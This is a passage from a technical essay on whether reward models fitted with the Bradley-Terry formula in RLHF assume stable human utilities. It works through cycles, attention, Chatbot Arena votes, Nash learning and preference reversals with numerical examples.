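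A developer who shows annotators two answers at a time can therefore set Debreu's objection aside while fitting the reward model. It becomes relevant if the developer uses the scores to predict which of ten answers people would pick, since several of the ten may be near-copies. If annotators rank several answers instead, whether the objection applies depends on how the developer fits the rankings. Suppose the listener ranks Debussy first 60% of the time and last otherwise, with the Beethovens in random order. Breaking these rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did with theirs, again gives 60%, 60% and 50%. But the objection would apply if the developer used Luce's rule on whole rankings, because no scores could match both the share of first places and the results for pairs.

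Near-duplicates can cause problems in pairwise choices for a different reason. In an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, a boy can't decide between a pony and a bicycle. He would almost always take a bicycle with a bell over the same bicycle without one, but the bell would hardly affect his choice between the bicycle and the pony. If he takes the bell 95% of the time and is evenly split between the pony and the plain bicycle, the Bradley-Terry formula requires him to take the bicycle with the bell over the pony 95% of the time too, though 52% might be more realistic.

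The boy may still have fixed utilities. His doubts about bicycles apply equally to both, so they cancel out when he compares the two bicycles but not when he compares either with the pony. In Thurstone's terms, the noise in the two bicycles is correlated. Yellott shows that correlated noise is harmless in Thurstone's standard model, but that model assumes the same correlation for every pair, which isn't true here. Reward models often face the same problem, because language models often produce answers that differ by a single sentence.

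### Choosing in proportion to a probability

An annotator might instead have a sense of what a good answer looks like, and favour answers in proportion to how well they match it. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes this sense as an implicit preference distribution, which assigns a probability p to every possible answer. The annotator picks A over B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If p is three in a million for one poem and two in a million for another, the annotator picks the first 60% of the time.

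This is again the Bradley-Terry formula, with log p in place of the score. Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if annotators choose this way, the best possible reward model recovers log p, up to a constant. They tested this on a simulated annotator whose distribution had two peaks, and a reward model trained on 32,768 comparisons reproduced both. On this reading, the reward model learns how probable each output is in the annotator's distribution. A developer could have a language model sample outputs with those probabilities rather than look for the highest-scoring one.

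The same labels can also support different conclusions about p. Dumoulin and colleagues show this for direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. If annotators judge how much each output improves on what the original language model would have produced, the method recovers p itself. If they choose in proportion to p, it produces a blend of p and the original model. Both kinds of annotator could give identical labels, so the developer couldn't tell from the data which kind had produced them.

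Mistakes about the annotator can have strange results. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated one annotator with a language model trained only on long sentences, with 30 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). When it chose in proportion to probability, it preferred short sentences to long ones about 97% of the time. A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below one, so longer sentences tend to have lower probabilities whatever the annotator likes. When the researchers corrected for length, in effect by averaging the log probability over the tokens, the annotator preferred short sentences only about 5% of the time. Both rules fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the cycle condition can't show which one an annotator follows.

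In their other example of failure, one annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. The hot-coffee drinker supplies 60% of the labels, but the dataset doesn't record who made each choice. A model trained as if all the labels came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

The problem is easier to see in a simplified version where both drinkers rank lukewarm coffee second and always pick the option they prefer. Hot beats lukewarm in 60% of comparisons, lukewarm beats iced in 60%, and hot beats iced in 60%, because only the hot-coffee drinker makes each of those choices. Given the first two figures, the formula requires hot to beat iced in 69.2%. No single score can match the two drinkers' combined choices, even though each drinker has a stable utility function. When Dumoulin and colleagues instead simulated one annotator who liked both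 iced and hot coffee, and who chose in proportion to a distribution with a peak at each, the reward model could match the choices.

The same thing happened with text. One simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, and training on their combined choices produced many medium-length sentences. Training on the choices of a single annotator who liked both short and long sentences produced both. Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice, but the same method failed on the sentences.

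### Pairs that nobody compared

In the datasets described in the previous section, a large language model wrote every preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote every rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that such data can fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Their theorem requires only that, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two sources.

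Write p₊ for the probability that the first source produces an answer and p₋ for the probability that the second does. A appears as the winner and B as the loser with probability p₊(A) × p₋(B). The reverse happens with probability p₊(B) × p₋(A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that A is the winner when the two meet:

odds of A over B = [p₊(A) / p₋(A)] / [p₊(B) / p₋(B)]

The odds are a ratio of two quantities, one for each answer, so the log odds are the difference between the answers' scores, where each score is r = log(p₊ / p₋). Suppose the large model writes poem A three times in a thousand and poem B twice in a thousand, while the small model writes each once in a thousand. The scores are then log 3 and log 2, and A is the winner in 60% of the pairs that contain both. Scores of this kind always satisfy the cycle condition, even though nobody has read either poem. An answer scores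 high when it is typical of the large model and untypical of the small one.

The theorem has a weaker converse. Whenever choice probabilities fit the formula, some pair of independent sources would produce the same probabilities. The source of losers can be any distribution that covers all the answers, and multiplying each answer's probability by e^r, then rescaling so that the total is one, gives the source of winners. The actual data may still have arisen another way. Annotators who chose between poems could have produced the same percentages, and we couldn't tell from the percentages alone.

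Independence can fail even for artificial data. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it fails when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, for example by correcting an error, and that the formula may then be a poor description. The winner and loser are near-duplicates, like Savage's two bicycles.

Hamilton and colleagues also collect derivations of the Bradley-Terry model that make no claim about where the choices came from. One starts from the number of comparisons each option won. Many sets of pair probabilities would give these totals on average, so a statistician who wants to assume as little as possible beyond the totals can pick the set with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In that set, the log odds for each pair are the difference between two numbers, one for each option, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Another derivation assumes that the totals contain all the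 information in the data about the options' strengths, and reaches the same formula.

These derivations help those who defend the score as a summary, because they show exactly what it summarises. But a cautious guess from win totals can be wrong about individual pairs, because the totals don't record which opponents each option beat. Hamilton and colleagues report that Luce himself doubted whether the entropy principle applied to choice.

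### What the formula implies about a mind

The formula holds exactly only if each pair of answers has a definite choice probability and these probabilities satisfy the cycle condition. Fixed utilities with Gumbel noise would produce such probabilities, but so would an annotator who chooses in proportion to an implicit distribution, or two language models with no annotator. A perfect fit is therefore compatible with stable utilities but is not evidence that they caused the choices.

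Stable utilities don't guarantee a fit either. Xing considers annotators with settled values who give some comparisons more attention than others. Suppose that, on careful reflection, poems A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Annotators give full attention to A against B and B against C, so the log odds are 1 in each case and the better poem wins 73% of the time. A and C are long and have different layouts, so annotators give that comparison only half as much attention. This halves the gap from 2 to 1, and A again wins 73% of the time. The formula requires 88%, so no score fits these choices, even though the annotators' values never changed.

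If annotators paid half as much attention to every comparison, all the gaps would shrink in proportion and a score would still fit. Some biases can't be detected from the fit either. Suppose annotators give any answer with bullet points a bonus of 2, and B has them while A doesn't. On reflection A is better by 1, but its log odds against B are 1 − 2 = −1, so annotators choose it only 27% of the time. The log odds around every cycle still sum to zero, because an answer's bonus is the same whatever it is compared with. Under Xing's result, a score can therefore fit perfectly and still rank answers differently from how annotators would on reflection.

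The choices of people who change their minds can also meet or fail the cycle condition. One person might want hot coffee on 60% of days and iced coffee on the rest, with lukewarm always second. Asked on random days, this person gives the same three 60% figures as the two coffee drinkers, and no score fits. If another person's liking for each drink shifts independently from day to day with Gumbel noise, a score fits exactly. Neither person has constant preferences, so the cycle condition tests only the pattern of variation and can't show whether anything constant underlies the choices.

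*Probabilising the consumer*, a history of probabilistic choice in economics, dates the idea to the 1930s and describes it as a way to bring some behavioural instability into the pure theory of rational choice. The assumption that people never waver therefore comes from the particular form of the choice probabilities and from how someone explains their cause, not from the use of probabilities itself.

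### Rankings, log odds and gambles

People use the word "utility" for at least three different scales. A ranking records only which option is better. On the log-odds scale, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, the gap between two options' scores also shows how reliably people choose one over the other. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility scale, the gaps describe which risks a person would accept.

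Their theorem, that rational choices between gambles maximise average utility, has four axioms. Completeness means a person can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means preferences never go in circles. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference between them.

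Continuity also provides a way to measure this utility. If A has a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0, B's utility is the probability q at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability q and C otherwise. Suppose someone chooses A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69.2% of the time. On the log-odds scale, B is exactly halfway between A and C. But if this person is indifferent between B and the gamble when it has a 90% chance of yielding A, B's utility is 0.9, and the step from C to B is nine times as large as the step from B to A. The two results don't conflict, because the first is based on how often the person chooses each option and the second on which gambles they would accept in place of B.

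| Scale | What fixes it | What can change without affecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which option the person prefers | Any change to the numbers that keeps their order |
| Log odds | How often people choose one option over another | Adding the same amount to every number |
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility | Which gambles the person would accept in place of a sure thing | Adding the same amount to every number, or multiplying them all by the same positive number |

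The difference matters when an error is easy to miss. Suppose two answers to a medical question are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. If 95% of annotators choose the correctly spelled answer, the log-odds gap is 2.9. Now suppose one of two other answers recommends a dangerous dose, which most annotators fail to notice. If 55% choose the safe answer, the gap is only 0.2. Yet anyone who understood the consequences would run a much greater risk to avoid the wrong dose than to avoid the spelling mistake. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because something is hidden, like this one, from those that are hard because the answers are close in value, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns a small gap to both.

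The unit of the log-odds scale also depends on how noisy the choices are. If annotators tire and the noise in their choices doubles, a gap of two points shrinks to one and an 88% majority falls to 73%, even though nobody's attitude to any gamble has changed. A developer could connect the scales by assuming that the fixed values in Thurstone's model are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities and that every comparison is equally noisy. But comparisons between sure things can't test this additional assumption about people. Sun and colleagues think a developer needs only the ranking for optimisation, but that depends on how the developer uses the score.

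Fitting a scalar reward to comparisons doesn't rely on the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Annotators choose between answers, not gambles, and none of the derivations above uses the theorem's four axioms. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, calls the theorem "the result RLHF leans on to justify fitting a scalar reward" and objects that essentially none of its axioms hold in RLHF, partly because preferences can go in circles. His doubts about people may well be right, but the theorem becomes relevant only later, when a developer trains a language model to maximize its average score over the answers it might give. The sizes of the gaps between scores then determine which risks are worth taking.

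## What the fit returns when no single score matches the choices

Suppose annotators choose poem A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time. These choices break the cycle condition, so no three scores reproduce them. The fit still returns the scores with the lowest loss. If each pair comes up equally often, those scores are 0.27 for A, 0 for B and −0.27 for C. They predict that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% and A beats C 63%, so each prediction is off by about three percentage points.

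### The nearest scores

Pukdee and colleagues prove in general that minimising the average loss finds the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the real choice probabilities. The loss has two parts. One comes from the annotators' own disagreement, and no choice of scores can reduce it. The other, which the fit minimises, is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real choice probabilities and the predicted ones. This divergence is zero when two probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

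This average weights each pair by its share of the comparisons, so a pair that annotators judged 1,000 times counts 1,000 times as much as a pair they judged once. If the choices satisfy the cycle condition, the weights make no difference in the long run, because the fit can match every compared pair at once. Otherwise, reducing errors on some pairs means leaving errors on others, and the weights determine which pairs have the errors.

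When every option has its own score, the best-fitting scores predict the right number of wins for each option. With 100 comparisons of each pair, poem A wins 120 times, B 100 times and C 80 times. The fitted scores predict that A beats B 57% of the time, B beats C 57% of the time and A beats C 63% of the time, which gives the same totals. The predictions are wrong only about how many of each poem's wins came against each opponent.

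Xing shows that the nearest scores can put options in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 on careful reflection. For some small number ε, the log odds are ε for A over both B and C, and 5ε for B over C. So most people choose the better option in each pair, but the margin is much larger for B over C.

For small gaps the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so matching the win totals comes down to matching sums of log odds. A's log odds against the other two sum to ε + ε = 2ε. B's sum to −ε + 5ε = 4ε. If C's score is 0 and each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores must satisfy:

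(r(A) − r(B)) + r(A) = 2ε

(r(B) − r(A)) + r(B) = 4ε

The solution is r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3. B ranks above A, although A is worth more and most people prefer it.

Xing notes that the reversal also occurs at moderate gaps, such as ε = 0.4. Solving the exact equations for that case gives scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C:

| Comparison | Share of annotators | Prediction from the fitted scores |
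|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times and A only 120, because B picks up so many wins against C.

If the developer leaves out the comparisons of B with C, scores can match the remaining choices exactly, with A 0.4 above both B and C. A is on top again, though no one's choices have changed. The new scores wrongly rate B and C as equal, when 88% of people would choose B over C. Even if the developer keeps some comparisons of B with C, A takes the lead once they are only about half as common as those of each other pair.

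In RLHF, the pairs that annotators compare depend largely on which answers the language model tends to write. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model therefore depends on the model that produced its training data. As training changes the language model, a reward model from an earlier round may no longer be the nearest fit for the new answers, even if the annotators would judge every pair as before.

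### When an even split hides a difference

Xing attributes the uneven margins to uneven attention. An incoherent answer gives itself away at once, while a false claim in a fluent answer may take research to find. Xing writes the log odds of choosing A over B as:

log odds = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here the values are those an annotator would assign by the developer's intended standard after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β measures how much attention the comparison gets and can differ from pair to pair. The term η covers everything that biases the choice regardless of value, such as the answers' order or format. In the example above, η is zero and β is ε for A against B, ε/2 for A against C and 5ε for B against C.

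The form of the equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of getting more information. If someone balances the two perfectly, β is one divided by the cost of information, so doubling the cost halves the influence of any difference in value. Xing uses this result to motivate the equation and does not claim to derive annotators' behaviour from it.

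On this account, a 50–50 split can mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better and nobody noticed. When η is zero, the two cases produce identical data. If β is zero, another label on an evenly split pair is random and gives no information about value, although statisticians ordinarily favor such pairs because a new label there is most informative about the gap between the answers.

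Even when annotators are somewhat attentive, a developer may need many labels to tell which of two answers is better. Reducing their attention to a tenth requires roughly a hundred times as many labels. Suppose the answers differ in value by one point and the developer wants at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels if β is 1, and at least 325 if β is 0.1.

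A more basic difficulty is that choices alone can't separate value, attention and bias. For example, uneven attention could produce the 60% choices among the three poems if A is the best poem and C the worst. But C could also be the best and A the worst, if some feature of the layout biases every choice the other way. Xing proves that any set of values can account for any set of choice probabilities, given suitable biases. Even if we rule out bias, any values that agree with the majority on every pair can still account for the choices. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't narrow down the possible values.

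Response times could help a developer tell a near-tie from a large difference that annotators missed. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference each time. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and by how much (one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question), but only 0.0001 bits of that concerned the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about size, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, judging angles is very different from judging advice, and a quick answer can also come from someone who never looked for the flaw.

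In the same data, a given difference in angle moved the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least. An extra second of looking at one bar went with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about as much as a full step of real difference. Xing cautions that people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

### How large the misfit is in real votes

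Xing tested whether one score per language model could account for visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena. The dataset had 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing removed ties, which were 31% of the total, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The test splits the log odds into a part that the best-fitting scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Chance would produce some cyclic part even if scores could fit the true odds perfectly, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from a fitted Bradley-Terry model with the same number of votes per pair. The average cyclic share in these datasets was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of them reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

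So the data reject a single score, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 bits of this remain after allowing for noise in the votes. With the three poems that annotators choose 60% of the time, a loss of 0.0032 bits corresponded to predictions that were off by about three percentage points. A developer who only wants to predict votes between models would lose very little accuracy by using one score per model.

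The rejection also depends on some choices in the analysis. It holds with a minimum of 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and it disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, and there was no excess for mathematics. Attention could explain the coding figure, since code is hard to check, but that figure is not significant on its own (p = 0.088).

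Xing adds that the site chose which models to pair and that the votes mix many prompts and many people, which can produce cycles even when every voter is consistent. So the result doesn't show that limited attention caused the cycles. It also concerns whole language models, whose wins and losses average over thousands of answers. A reward model has to score individual answers to one prompt, and the misfit among those could be larger or smaller.

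### Cycles in the choices of language models

The AI systems that label many preference datasets are much easier to test for cycles than people are, because researchers can repeat a comparison as often as they like. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven openly available language models this way, so their findings are about those models, not people. They had each model compare every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, potential victims of a self-driving car, US cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording and showed each pair in both orders.

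Their test is more lenient than the cycle condition. It requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The three poems at 60% pass. So does any model that gives each option one fixed value and adds independent noise with the same distribution for every option, whatever the shape of that distribution. A failure therefore rules out all of these models, including Bradley-Terry.

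All seven models failed on all four tasks, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. The size of the failures varied widely. For OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, violations averaged about nine percentage points more than noise would produce, while for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations the excess was 0.02 points. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

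Chawla and colleagues propose that each language model draws on several internally consistent orderings, one of which governs any given reply. In most cases, a statistical model with up to five orderings predicted held-out choices at least as well as one with a single ordering. The orderings needn't reflect values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about cities fitted a mixture in which Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Cities have a true order by population, so the disagreement between these orderings reflects confusion about a fact.

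The proposal doesn't explain every case. On the car dilemmas, the analysis found only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B, but the model's choices still failed the test. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that noise shared between options could look like several orderings, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models. Whatever their cause, the failures matter to developers who use AI judges, because a reward model trained on such labels fits one score as closely as it can to choices that did not come from a single score.

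### Learning from comparisons without a score

The most direct remedy is to learn the choice probabilities instead of a score. A pairwise preference model takes a prompt and two answers and estimates how often people would choose the first. It can represent any pattern of choices, including a cycle in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. However, it needs more computation than a reward model. With nine answers, a developer has to run it on 36 pairs, whereas a reward model reads each answer once.

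Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid most of that cost. Their general preference model gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single one. In the simplest version there are two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow on a clock face. An answer beats any other whose arrow lies less than half a turn clockwise from its own. If A points to 12, B to 4 and C to 8, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. For arrows with coordinates (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), the log odds of A over B are:

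log odds = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If the arrows have length one and point to 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, the log odds for each pair have a size of 0.87, so each answer beats the next in the cycle 70% of the time. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger versions use several arrows per answer and weight them according to the prompt.

Even if we know all the choice probabilities, we still have to decide what the language model should write. Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and each is trained to write the answer people would prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that people prefer at least half the time when it is compared with any other.

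Their main example is a cycle. With slightly uneven numbers, suppose people choose A over B 67.2% of the time, B over C 67.2% and C over A 65.7%. If every pair comes up equally often and nothing penalises the language model for drifting from its starting point, the methods give these results:

| Method | What it learns | What the language model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | Scores of 0.02, 0 and −0.02 | A every time |
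| General preference model, trained against a fixed, even mix of the three | All three percentages | A every time |
| Nash learning | All three percentages | A 34.3%, B 31.3%, C 34.3% |

The Bradley-Terry scores fit these choices poorly. They predict that A beats C 51% of the time, but only 34.3% of people choose A. Although A leads by just 0.02, a model trained on the scores always writes A, and a rival that always wrote C would beat it 65.7% of the time. No rival beats the Nash mixture more than half the time. A tiny shift in the percentages could switch the reward-trained model from always writing A to always writing C, but it would barely change the mixture.

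The second row of the table shows that a richer preference model isn't enough by itself, because training against a fixed opponent still gives each answer a single score, its average result against that opponent. Zhang and colleagues therefore update the opponent after each round, and they prove that, under idealised conditions, the average of the successive models approaches an equilibrium.

Nash learning also gives a different result from the Bradley-Terry fit when there is no majority cycle. In Xing's example with ε = 0.4, A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so the Nash solution is to write A. That solution stays the same however often annotators compare B with C, provided the preference model has learned the probabilities accurately. Munos and colleagues accept that with limited data, a preference model will be less accurate for pairs that seldom come up.

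It is less clear whether anyone wants a mixture. Munos and colleagues think it better reflects the diversity of preferences in a population. But in a three-way cycle, each answer's share depends on the margin between the other two. B gets the smallest share above because C's lead over A is the smallest of the three, regardless of how much anyone likes B. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* objects that Nash learning guards against the worst possible opponent, a pessimistic aim that may not suit a language model, since someone who asks for a poem has no rival poem in mind.

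That paper proposes an alternative in which the language model repeatedly replaces its current answer with another, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one. With the percentages above and a starting model that writes all three answers equally often, the model ends up writing A about 34% of the time and each of the others about 33%. The paper also proves that if the part of the preferences that no score can capture is small, this method and the paper's version of Nash learning both end up close to ordinary RLHF. If answers resemble the models in Chatbot Arena, where the cyclic share was only a few per cent, switching methods is unlikely to change the results dramatically.

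### Measured gains

The experiments mostly support this. Zhang and colleagues built four sets of cyclic preferences from ratings for honesty, helpfulness and similar qualities. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted between 50% and 63%. Any ranking of three options in a cycle must get at least one of the three comparisons wrong, so 63% is close to the most a single score could achieve, although Zhang and colleagues describe the Bradley-Terry results as little better than guessing.

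On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their method raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on RewardBench 2, a newer and harder test. With the larger base model, the Bradley-Terry reward model scored 70.10% and the general preference model 70.08%.

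Huang and colleagues also found that the general preference model can fail when one answer beats every answer in a cycle. Suppose a fourth poem, D, is better than A, B and C. On the clock face, D can beat only answers within half a turn clockwise, but A, B and C are spread around the whole face, so D can't beat all three. Giving each answer more numbers helps, but for any fixed quantity, some cycle causes the same failure. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the arrows, so that D can win on its score alone. This hybrid reached 70.95% on RewardBench 2, less than one percentage point above the plain reward model.

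These gains may have little to do with cycles. When each test item has a correct answer, a single score could in principle get every item right. The gains might come instead from the extra numbers making the model more flexible or easier to train.

Zhang and colleagues trained language models with each kind of preference model and compared the results 12 times on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against a reference. The general preference model produced a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.7 and 4.9 points. But it also produced longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. After correction for length, it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model in 10 of the 12. In one comparison, switching from Bradley-Terry to the general preference model raised the raw win rate from 42.1% to 45.6% but lowered the corrected rate from 40.0% to 36.1%.

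Huang and colleagues report clearer improvements. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, training with their hybrid gave a win rate of 46.8%, against 40.9% for training with a Bradley-Terry reward model. But they also changed the training procedure, so the gain can't all be attributed to the preference model, and GPT models again judged the responses.

Munos and colleagues compared 12 variants of Nash learning with ordinary RLHF on a summarising task, using a large language model as the judge. The best variant beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons. Four others did slightly or moderately better than RLHF, and seven lost to it, one of them in 85% of comparisons. The researchers say they didn't set out to show that either method was superior, and that a fair test would also have to account for the quality of the learned models.

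### What these methods still assume

Nash learning and general preference models don't need anyone to have a utility function, but they do need a definite choice probability for each pair of answers. Munos and colleagues describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one answer to the other, given the prompt. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the preference model in Nash learning the same way. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the Nash learning game has exactly one equilibrium, so these fixed probabilities determine what the language model should write.

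The methods also assume that the probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over A sum to one, whichever answer appears first. Some annotators may violate this assumption by favouring whichever answer is on the left of the screen. Preference models can violate it too. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model trained to compare two answers often changes its prediction when the answers swap places, even if the developers shuffled the order during training. Their own formula gives the same prediction in either order, so it cannot represent an order effect in people.

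Learning the probabilities accurately also does not solve the problem of attention. Xing points out that a pairwise model can recover the choices people make, including cyclic ones, without recovering what they would value on reflection.

Like a reward model, a pairwise model does not take the date or the wording of the question as input. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B when asked which answer is more helpful, but only 45% do when asked which they would rather receive. If the model is trained on equal numbers of both kinds of choice, without labels showing which question each person answered, it will predict that 52.5% choose A, which is wrong for both questions.

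## Whether people's answers are stable enough to measure

People who compare the same two answers a second time often choose differently. A random utility model predicts these reversals even when the utility function is fixed, so they don't by themselves show that people lack one. Suppose an annotator's values for two poems never change, but noise makes them pick the poem they value less 20% of the time. They pick their favourite both times in 64% of cases (0.8²) and the other poem both times in 4% (0.2²), so their two choices match only 68% of the time.

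### What a retest can show

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest with the same result. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants saw some of their pairs again, without being shown their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%).

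Participants had also rated the strength of each preference. When they had called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". A fixed utility with noise predicts this pattern too, since noise reverses a small difference in utility more easily than a large one. If every pair in a group had the same choice probability, these figures would mean that people picked their favourite about 85% of the time in the strong cases and 71% in the slight ones.

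This sample is too small to establish much. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence interval for overall agreement runs from about 57% to 77%, and the true uncertainty is larger because only ten people made all the choices. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a difference as big as the one observed would still turn up by chance about one time in six. The researchers had selected pairs whose answers differed substantially, which may have made agreement higher than usual, but they also counted a move to "about the same" as a change, which lowers it. They nevertheless cited the low agreement on slight preferences as their reason for using only the strong ones, which were 291 of the 673 preferences they had collected.

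A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not show what kind of behaviour produces the 68%. Suppose an annotator has a settled favourite in 36% of pairs and chooses at random in the rest. Agreement is then 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5, which is 68% again. Two replies per pair are not enough to distinguish this annotator from one who leans 80–20 on every pair. Yet a perfect reward model would predict 80% of the choices of the annotator who leans 80–20, and only 68% of the choices of the one who often chooses at random.

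To refute the claim that people have fixed utility functions, researchers need to find changes in people's answers that noise would not produce, such as shifts in the same direction whenever the question changes.

### Preference reversals

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published a case of this kind in 1971. They asked people about pairs of gambles, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot. In a typical pair from this line of research, the safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet, but when they state the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they ask more for the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair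 where they had chosen the safe bet.

Economists had reason to be suspicious of the earlier results, since students with nothing to gain may not think hard about prices. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, describe experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The reversals persisted with real money at stake. Students who chose the safe bet priced the long shot higher in 69 of 99 cases, while those who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher in only 22 of 174.

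Random error does not easily explain this imbalance. Suppose a student prefers the safe bet, and choices and prices each favor the wrong bet 20% of the time. The student then chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. The opposite reversal has the same probability, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%. The same holds for a student who prefers the long shot. If choices and prices are equally noisy, the two kinds of reversal should therefore be about equally common, but Grether and Plott found three times as many of one as of the other.

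A defender of fixed utilities can drop the assumption that choices and prices are equally noisy. Grether and Plott's counts fit a model in which only 12% of students really prefer the safe bet, choices are wrong 32% of the time, and prices put the bets in the wrong order 8% of the time. But this makes choices far less reliable than prices, and Shah and colleagues found the opposite when they compared direct choices with choices inferred from numbers. The model can also be tested by asking students to choose twice between the same bets, since it predicts that they will make the same choice only 57% of the time.

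Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) tested whether preference reversals disappear once the theory allows preferences to be probabilistic. They found that people were fairly regular in both their choices and their valuations, but that choosing and valuing seemed to draw on different thought processes. Collins and James (2015) attribute more to noise, and conclude that random choice and the way people are asked to respond together explain reversals. Both accounts need more than noise around one fixed set of values to explain reversals.

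Experience can reduce preference reversals. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid for gambles in repeated auctions, with money at stake and immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds most people's bids agreed with their choices. The auctions may have helped people discover what they had wanted all along, or may have taught them a consistent way to bid. Annotators seldom get comparable feedback, because picking the worse of two poems has no consequences for them.

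If developers only ask annotators to choose, a single score can fit the choices perfectly despite preference reversals, because the conflict appears only when someone asks for a rating or a price. But reversals undermine the claim that the score measures a value the annotator would express however the developer asked.

### Choices that go in circles

A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no utility function. The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce such cases in 1969 with five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24 as the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ so little in their chances that people may ignore the difference and take the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles is obvious, so the same people may choose the safer one, which makes their preferences circular.

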